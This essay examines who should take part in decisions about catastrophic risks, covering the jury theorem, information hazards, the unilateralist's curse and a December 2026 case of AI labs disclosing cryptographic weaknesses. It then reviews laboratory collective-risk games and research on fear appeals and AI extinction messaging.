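Two arguments for participation are easy to confuse. The argument from fairness is that people deserve a say in decisions that could kill them, whether or not they judge well. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and the refusal counts even if it is a mistake.

The argument from accuracy is that a larger and more varied group is more likely to reach the right answer. Its classic form is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem requires that each member be right more than half the time and that the members' errors be uncorrelated (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The table gives the chance that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is correct. In the last row,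 everybody relies on the same source for half of the questions, and that source is right 60% of the time.

| | 5 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 68% | 98% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 32% | 2% |
| Each right 60% of the time, with a shared source for half the questions | 64% | 79% |

Adding people makes a group less accurate when its members are more often wrong than right. If members share a source, adding people helps only up to a limit, which is 80% in the last row. A hundred researchers who trained at the same few universities and read the same books may provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions, and a moderately well-informed outsider who makes different mistakes can add more than another insider.

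For existential risks, nobody can check the first condition, because there are no past cases on which to score experts or anyone else. The theorem also needs a question with a correct answer, such as whether a pathogen could spread through the air. How much risk of a pandemic is acceptable for the sake of a vaccine is largely a matter of values, so arguments about who should take part in that decision have to rest mainly on fairness.

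The two arguments can also support different choices of participants. Fairness is a reason to include everyone at risk, while accuracy is a reason to include people who have relevant knowledge and do not all know the same thing.

### Objections to wide participation

*Expertise is scarce.* Few people understand virus engineering or the training of AI models, and an hour's briefing will not change that. Larger numbers can partly make up for this, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. A majority of five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time is correct in about 84% of cases, and so is a majority of 101 independent laypeople who are each right only 55% of the time. But if a misleading briefing lowers the laypeople's accuracy to 45%, their majority is right in only 16% of cases. Their verdict therefore depends heavily on whoever prepares the briefing, usually an expert.

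Another worry is that voters will neglect future people. Because future people cannot take part, the argument from fairness also counts against its own supporters. Cremer and Kemp largely avoid this difficulty by proposing that the field focus on existing humans and their preferences. Longtermists will object that this assumes the point at issue. The surveys Cremer and Kemp cite do not settle what living people want for later generations, because the answers varied with the context and wording of the questions.

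Deliberation is also slow, and a dangerous technology may advance faster than the discussion. In 1974 American microbiologists dealt with this by agreeing to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. A pause of this kind gives time for deliberation only if everyone able to do the work joins it.

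Organised interests may capture an open process, since a company can send lawyers to every hearing while most citizens have to work. Choosing participants by lot, as in citizens' assemblies, makes it harder for lobbies to fill the room, though they can still try to influence the evidence. Closed fields face a similar risk from concentrated funding. Cremer and Kemp's 2021 preprint lists the sources of funding for existential-risk research. By December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose money came from two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

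Democratic control may suit some decisions better than others. A funder who needed majority approval for every grant would find it hard to back long shots or problems that few people had heard of, which once included existential risks. This is a good reason to let independent funders control some research money, but a much weaker reason to avoid democratic control over whether to build something that could kill people who never agreed to it.

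### When the information is the danger

People discussing how to prevent a catastrophe need information, some of which could help someone cause it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several forms of this problem. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general insight, such as the possibility of using nuclear fission in a bomb, because a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because a well-organised public debate about society's worst vulnerabilities would help someone who wants to do harm choose among a huge number of options.

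Trying to suppress an idea can add to the danger. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, it helped make the book a bestseller. Secrecy also benefits those who hold the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders.

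Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he does not conclude that secrecy is usually right. In other cases, he thinks it is best to invest less in discovering the dangerous facts. He leaves open whether society should restrict inquiry more than it does. If it should, he suggests bringing in outsiders to help decide which research to promote, since scholars will tend to favour their own fields, and perhaps giving democratic processes more influence over priorities. On this point he is closer to Cremer and Kemp than their criticism of his work might suggest.

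### One optimist is enough

Even well-meaning people who hold the same dangerous information can make a bad joint decision. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had each decided against releasing it, but the magazine could publish without anyone else's agreement.

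Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several parties can each take an irreversible step, such as publishing a discovery, and all care only about the common good. Each estimates the step's value with random error. If they decide separately, the step goes ahead whenever the most optimistic party thinks it worthwhile, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. The problem can therefore arise even when no one is selfish or generally biased towards action.

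The table shows how often a step goes ahead with five parties whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It covers a harmful step, with a true value of −1, and a beneficial step, with a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | over 99% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
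| All five must agree | under 1% | 42% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

If twenty parties could each act alone, the harmful step would go ahead 97% of the time. Giving everyone a veto prevents that but blocks the beneficial step more often than not, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and mention the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as possible examples. This matters for the design of widely inclusive processes, because letting every party block a decision has very different effects from letting every party be heard.

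Learning what the others think lowers the error in both directions. If each laboratory keeps its discovery and its opinion secret, the parties remain in the second row of the table until one of them decides to publish. A public debate would let them learn each other's views, but when the step in question is publication, debating the details in public is itself publication. Private consultation among the parties able to act avoids both problems, because they already hold the dangerous facts and can compare judgments without informing anyone new. A laboratory that values publication at +0.5 and hears that four others put it at −0.9, −1.2, −1.5 and −1.9 has good reason to think it has made a mistake.

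When the parties cannot identify one another, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In their example, where good and bad steps are equally common, the threshold should be 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. A party can also imagine a vote among everyone in its position and follow the result it expects.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War is an obvious objection to letting those able to act decide by vote, since most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The second reply also applies to many other decisions. If three parties can act and two are in favour, but nearly all of the millions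 of people who would bear the consequences are opposed, a vote of the three looks both unfair and unreliable. Excluding people who gave up the capability to act because they thought it dangerous also biases the vote towards those who kept it.

Private consultation therefore protects best against honest, independent mistakes and poorly against a mistake that all the insiders share, as the firms in an industry may if they would all profit from going ahead. A group that meets privately to stop a dangerous publication can also use those meetings to hide an embarrassing one.

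### How discussion itself can fail

People who are entitled to take part may still be unable to discuss the risks usefully. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists impaired discussion of extinction risk, along with unsafe development races, economic displacement and human enfeeblement, among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Politicisation can impair discussion in this way. Once concern about AI is associated with one political camp, members of the other have a reason to dismiss the evidence before examining it, and a technical correction starts to look like a change of sides. Impaired discussion is dangerous mainly because it leaves other problems unnoticed or unsolved, so its effects would be hard to measure even afterwards.

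Fear for their reputation can silence people even where there is no political quarrel. Bostrom points out that some subjects attract cranks, and that able researchers avoid those subjects for fear of looking foolish. Worry about funding may have a similar effect. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the 2021 preprint, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over, among other things, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. (EA, or effective altruism, is a philanthropic movement that has supported much of the field.) This is one side's account, and researchers who kept similar criticisms to themselves would have left no record, so the published cases cannot show how common the problem is.

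Invoking information hazards can also impair discussion. An outsider who hears "we have evidence, but it would be dangerous to share it" cannot tell a responsible expert from one who has no evidence. The outsider is then much like the audience in the formal models that has no reason to believe a warning.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

A recent case involved several of these arguments. Broken encryption could expose banks, governments and private messages everywhere, though it would not cause human extinction. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other cybersecurity offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged faster upgrades. The announcement did not explain what the companies had found, and confusion followed. Geller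 reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that by the next day specialists were telling businesses there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the government and the leading AI companies had already been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

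On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

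In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data but accepted some idea hazard, because every capable adversary now knows that there are weaknesses to find. They had a strong reason to accept this, since organisations will not replace working systems without being told why. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic had been more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher.

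Restricting disclosure is a separate question from restricting the research itself. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser drew this distinction on 4 December, and the AI companies cited her the next day. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. She opposes slowing the research because cryptography has become strong through open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an obvious interest in continuing their research, but these interests don't affect whether the argument is sound.

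Whether a pause helps depends on how adversaries would get the results. If they would soon find the weaknesses themselves, a pause mostly delays defenders. If they are well behind and would rely on theft, each new result gives them more to steal. Bostrom warned of the second possibility in 2011, writing that a country far ahead in military research may end up fighting its own inventions. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's view, but both are American firms at the frontier, so their success is weak evidence of how soon a weaker laboratory abroad would follow.

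The consultation was also narrow. It brought together the companies able to make the discoveries and a government able to warn others, in line with the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse, but it did not include the billions of people who rely on encryption. VandeHei approved of the cooperation but compared the NSA's wider, undisclosed scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration had already rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it kept the process hidden.

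## Laboratory games in which groups talk before a collective loss

To see whether people keep promises that cost nothing to make, experimenters have let groups of volunteers exchange messages before a shared loss. Most of these experiments are modeled on climate change.

### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version, the collective-risk game, in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a probability they knew from the start. A fair share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round.

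When the chance of loss was 90%, players in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep €4 each, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share. The players could not talk to each other, and half of the ten groups still missed the target, mostly by a small margin. At a 50% chance of loss, contributing nothing was worth €20 on average, the same as paying a fair share, and nine of ten groups failed. At 10%, every group failed, which was reasonable because contributing nothing was worth €36 on average.

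The failures at 90% are the puzzling ones, because all the players would have gained from success. As in a stag hunt, paying made sense only if a player expected the others to pay.

### Rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added unequal wealth and non-binding announcements to the game. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer set everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" players with €28 each and the "rich" ones with €40. In half the groups, players could announce after the third and seventh rounds how much they planned to give. The table shows how many groups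 reached the target.

| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without. They call the effect of communication dramatic, but the sample is small. If announcements made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of announcements about 6% of the time. It is clearer that players meant what they announced. After the seventh round, equal groups said on average that they would add €29.60 in total, and they added €30. Unequal groups announced €32.60 and added €31.80.

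Poor players gained nothing on average from equal contributions. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14, but a poor player could also expect €14 on average if nobody paid and everyone took the gamble. The poor could therefore benefit only if the rich gave more. In successful unequal groups, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. This early generosity may have persuaded the poor to contribute, but the experimenters did not assign it at random, so groups with generous members may have differed in other ways too. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 62% of the rich.

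### What kind of talk helps

Even very crude communication seems to help. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, ran a similar game with 351 students in southern China. Between rounds, players in some groups answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to invest more. They saw only the majority's answers. The success rate rose from just over 50% to over 90% in groups of three, from over 30% to about 60% in groups of seven, and from about 10% to about 20% in groups of eleven. There were only eight groups of eleven in each condition, so the last increase amounts to roughly one extra success. Two smaller repetitions, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave similar results.

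Most groups fell behind in the early rounds, whether or not they could communicate. Among the groups that eventually failed, those without communication gave up and finished far short of the target, while those with it kept contributing and narrowly missed. Wang and colleagues conclude that encouraging answers from others kept cooperative players hopeful. This is plausible, but every group that answered the questions also saw the results, so answering alone may have had some effect. They also report that communication did not influence free riders. But they identified free riders by their low contributions, so a selfish player whom the messages persuaded to give more would have counted as a cooperator.

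The broader literature suggests that richer conversation works better. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from experiments on social dilemmas, in which individual and group interests conflict. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Players in collective-risk games usually exchange numbers through a computer, so these games may understate what a meeting could achieve. But most social-dilemma experiments do not involve a catastrophe, and in a collective-risk game more cooperation does not help a group that still misses its target.

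It is less clear why talk works. In the formal models, it works by changing what people expect of each other. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, ran a cooperation game in small communities and found that communication mainly helped people who were not socially close. Their analysis ruled out higher expectations of others and a better understanding of the game as explanations. They discuss the possibility that people feel obliged to keep commitments they made in discussion. If so, the results may not apply well to governments, where the official who makes a promise is often not the one who has to keep it.

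Talks that leave some parties out can still be useful. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) let only some members of a group communicate. Cooperative people then contributed more whether or not they had joined the talks, while more selfish people cooperated if they had joined. This suggests that including the parties most tempted to defect matters most.

### When nobody knows the threshold

In all the collective-risk games so far, players knew how much they needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when they don't know. They put 400 Magdeburg students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost about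 €15 from a separate fund.

Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal amount. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The players then each contributed once, all at the same time.

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips, and a fair share of 15 chips costs each player €6. If the others contribute their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15, plus the €0.75 the missing chips would have paid them, so keeping a pledge of 15 chips is the better choice.

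If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip the group gives after the first 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. The uncertainty turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who buys an expensive chip spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the ten players together gain €2.

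Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss. The table gives the average totals for ten groups in each version.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | Certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
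| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | Certain for 7 groups, 80% to 91% likely for 3 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups faced certain catastrophe, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. All four lost when a spinning wheel on the computer then chose the threshold.

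Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but most gave less than they had pledged, and overall they gave only about half of the amount pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. About seven in ten of these players said they had used the pledge mainly to show what they intended or to build trust, while around six in ten of those who did not know the threshold said their main aim had been to get others to contribute.

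Only about one in ten players who did not know the threshold trusted the others' pledges very much, compared with about half of those who knew it. Proposals also became strategic under uncertainty. The best total for the group was then 200 chips, which would have removed the danger, but only about a third of players proposed it. Many thought a lower target would look more realistic.

The players still gave more than theory predicted. A purely self-interested group would have contributed nothing, but more than a third of the players facing an unknown threshold gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

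Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share, so this uncertainty never gave players a reason to hold back. Scientists who cannot say how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore infer little from this result about how people would respond to a risk that some of them think is negligible.

All the groups in this experiment could communicate, so it shows when pledges are reliable but not how much they help. Every student had also played five practice rounds, each with different partners, and could learn from practice catastrophes in a way that governments facing extinction cannot.

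### Grading one another's pledges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether public scrutiny could help with unreliable pledges, soon after governments had adopted a review process in the Paris climate agreement. They divided 195 students into groups of five. Each group had 100 chips and faced a threshold somewhere between 50 and 100. Players set a group target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups they also graded each other from 1 to 6, as German schools do, but the grades did not affect earnings.

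Reviews raised players' proposed targets and pledges, but raised their contributions much less. When players knew that grading would follow either the pledges or the final contributions, they proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than players without reviews did. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when grading followed the final contributions. This increase lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but it was not statistically significant.

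The timing of the review affected what players rewarded. When they graded each other straight after the pledges, they gave better grades to those who had pledged more. When they graded each other at the end, they could compare pledges with contributions, and among players who contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. An early review may therefore encourage the large promises that make pledges hard to trust.

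One or two free riders were often enough to make a group fail. The six groups that made catastrophe certain averaged 1.66 players who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. Other players saw these low contributions and cut their own in the second stage, so transparency also gave cooperative players a reason to stop contributing.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

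Better science could help groups by narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a 2014 follow-up to Barrett and Dannenberg's game that used narrower threshold ranges but kept the average at 150 chips. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 140 to 160, but 40% did when it was 145 to 155.

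Those players knew the range from the start, whereas real warnings arrive after people have been acting on poorer information. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these less informed groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range. Players made proposals and pledges at the start and again halfway through.

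| What players knew about the threshold | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Part of the fall from 90% to 42% would have happened even if groups had contributed the same amount, because $120 guarantees safety when the threshold is known to be $120 but gives only a 50% chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Contributions also fell, from $119 to $101. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. After that warning, an average of $22 per member would have guaranteed safety, but only 20% of groups gave that much, and most aimed for about $20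 per member.

A warning may also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each and would again lose 90% of what was left if the group fell short. Each version had 25 groups. The table shows how many groups reached 100 and 150 tokens, the average thresholds before and after the warnings.

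| What players knew about the threshold | Reached 100 | Reached 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 100% | – |
| 50 to 150 throughout | 80% | – |
| 150 throughout | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

At the lower threshold, uncertainty did not do its usual harm in this experiment. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as those that knew it was 100. Slightly fewer of them reached 100 tokens, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. In their model, the best joint response to this range is to contribute about 119 tokens, more than under certainty, so a group pursuing its common interest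 has no reason to give less. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing an unexpected result. Repeated play may also help, because players can watch each other contribute before committing more, which the students in 2012 could not do.

Uncertainty did reduce contributions at the higher threshold. Groups also did worse there when the threshold was known, with more than a third missing a target of 150. If players shared the cost equally, reaching the lower target would leave each with 20 tokens and reaching the higher one would leave each with 10, compared with 4 if nobody contributed. This weakens the conclusion from 2012 that groups able to communicate are virtually assured of avoiding a known threshold. They may fail when avoiding it is expensive, even if doing so would still leave them better off.

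The warnings led groups to contribute more, which made up for a slower first half. By the end they had given about as much as groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the start, but most still fell short of 150. Pledges made after the halfway point predicted total contributions, whereas those made at the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries update their commitments when new evidence arrives. That may be good advice, but the later pledges had an advantage as predictions because players had already seen half of the contributions.

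### What the games leave out

In these games, the person who makes a promise also decides whether to keep it, but government negotiators usually need support at home. Voters may punish them for accepting a larger share of the burden than other countries, and a later government may abandon the commitment. The games also have no lobbies. Every player loses from a catastrophe and nobody outside the group profits from delay, whereas real companies may gain from a dangerous activity and pay others to defend it.

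Players also all know the rules and the odds, and in most of these experiments they can see exactly what each person has given. Countries, by contrast, state their climate pledges in different terms, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, so it is hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. Players also had no reason to doubt the experimenters who gave the mid-game warnings, whereas a real audience may suspect an expert's motives. The games are therefore a much better test of promises than of warnings.

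The stakes are small, with average earnings of about $20 in the Australian experiment, including a $10 attendance fee. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also let people save more by leaving others to pay. Most players are strangers who will not knowingly meet again. Governments deal with each other for decades, so they can build trust and punish broken promises, but they can also accumulate grievances.

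The games also model some dangers better than others. Players who contribute too much lose a little money, and those who contribute too little gain only what they save. In an arms or technology race, a party that holds back may give its rival a lasting advantage, so if the rival breaks a promise to hold back too, that party could lose far more than a player in these games.

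## Experiments and surveys on messages about catastrophe

Most of the evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from experiments in which volunteers read or watch something alarming and then report what they believe or intend to do. The messages usually concern personal health. Some deal with climate change, and only a few with nuclear war or AI.

### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat. Its success depends partly on whether people believe that the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). A leaflet about tetanus can encourage the first belief by explaining that the vaccine prevents the disease, and the second by explaining where to get it.

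*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who received the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. The effect was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones. High levels of fear worked no better than moderate levels, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

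Researchers disagree about whether frightening people can backfire. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that people reacted most defensively, such as by avoiding the subject or resenting the message, when they felt strong fear but had little confidence that they could respond effectively. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals were harmful on average. Both findings can be right, because some people may turn away from a message that moves others to act. Critics and defenders of fear appeals largely agree that these messages have little effect on people who doubt they can do anything about the threat.

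*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) tried to separate the effects of two kinds of information, using 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were able to take it made no detectable difference. The evidence for this contrast is indirect, because only one of the experiments varied the two kinds of information independently.

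If the finding holds for existential risks, it is a problem for campaigners. They can easily provide self-efficacy, since almost anyone can sign a petition about nuclear weapons or AI, but they cannot honestly promise that one more signature will noticeably reduce the danger.

The health results may not carry over to shared dangers. Only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 in 11 environmental comparisons, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. The 0.24 figure includes attitudes and the 0.06 figure does not, which may explain part of the gap between them. Environmental messages likely also have weaker effects than cancer messages because cancer screening benefits the person screened, whereas someone who cuts emissions alone gains almost nothing.

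*Can you picture it* (2025) tested messages about possible climate futures and found that people processed them differently depending on what they already believed governments and society could achieve. In an online experiment, *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) found that appeals to individuals made people feel their freedom was more threatened, and provoked more resistance, than appeals about policy.

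Most experiments measure the outcome before people have had much chance to act. In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues give the timing, researchers measured it on the same day as the message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake.

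### Sharing a warning and acting on it

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 climate messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people and measured talk and effort separately. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, 258 researchers took part, and they covered 63 countries partly because earlier research had relied heavily on rich Western countries.

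One of the 11 treatments described the effects of climate change in deliberately gloomy terms. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share climate information on social media. They also offered participants a tedious task, searching screens of numbers, and had a tree planted for each page completed.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other treatment. The largest increase from any treatment was 2.3% for beliefs and 2.6% for policy support. No treatment persuaded people to plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to plant fewer. Most of the benefits came from people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

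A campaign that judged its messages by how widely people shared them would therefore have chosen one that made people less willing to do the task. Searching for numbers is an odd stand-in for political action, and people who abandon a dull task might still change how they vote. But the result is a good reason not to treat attention as a sign that a warning has worked. Less alarming information can also fail. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a popular approach first promoted by the oil company BP, did not change their behaviour.

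### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction from AI because they think these warnings distract from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.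 To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
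| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised concern about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they adjusted their results for the greater risk of false positives. Both increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after this adjustment. In the third study, which measured the capability for existential harm on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer significant once adjusted.

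The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the best evidence of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a plausible range from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

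These results address only part of the critics' objection. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction warnings could still displace other subjects even if they don't reduce readers' concern about them.

### Believing a warning and being moved by it

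Two recent studies appear to conflict on whether it is worth telling the public that AI could cause human extinction. One found this the least motivating of six subjects, while the other found that one evening's discussion made people think extinction more likely.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in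 most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

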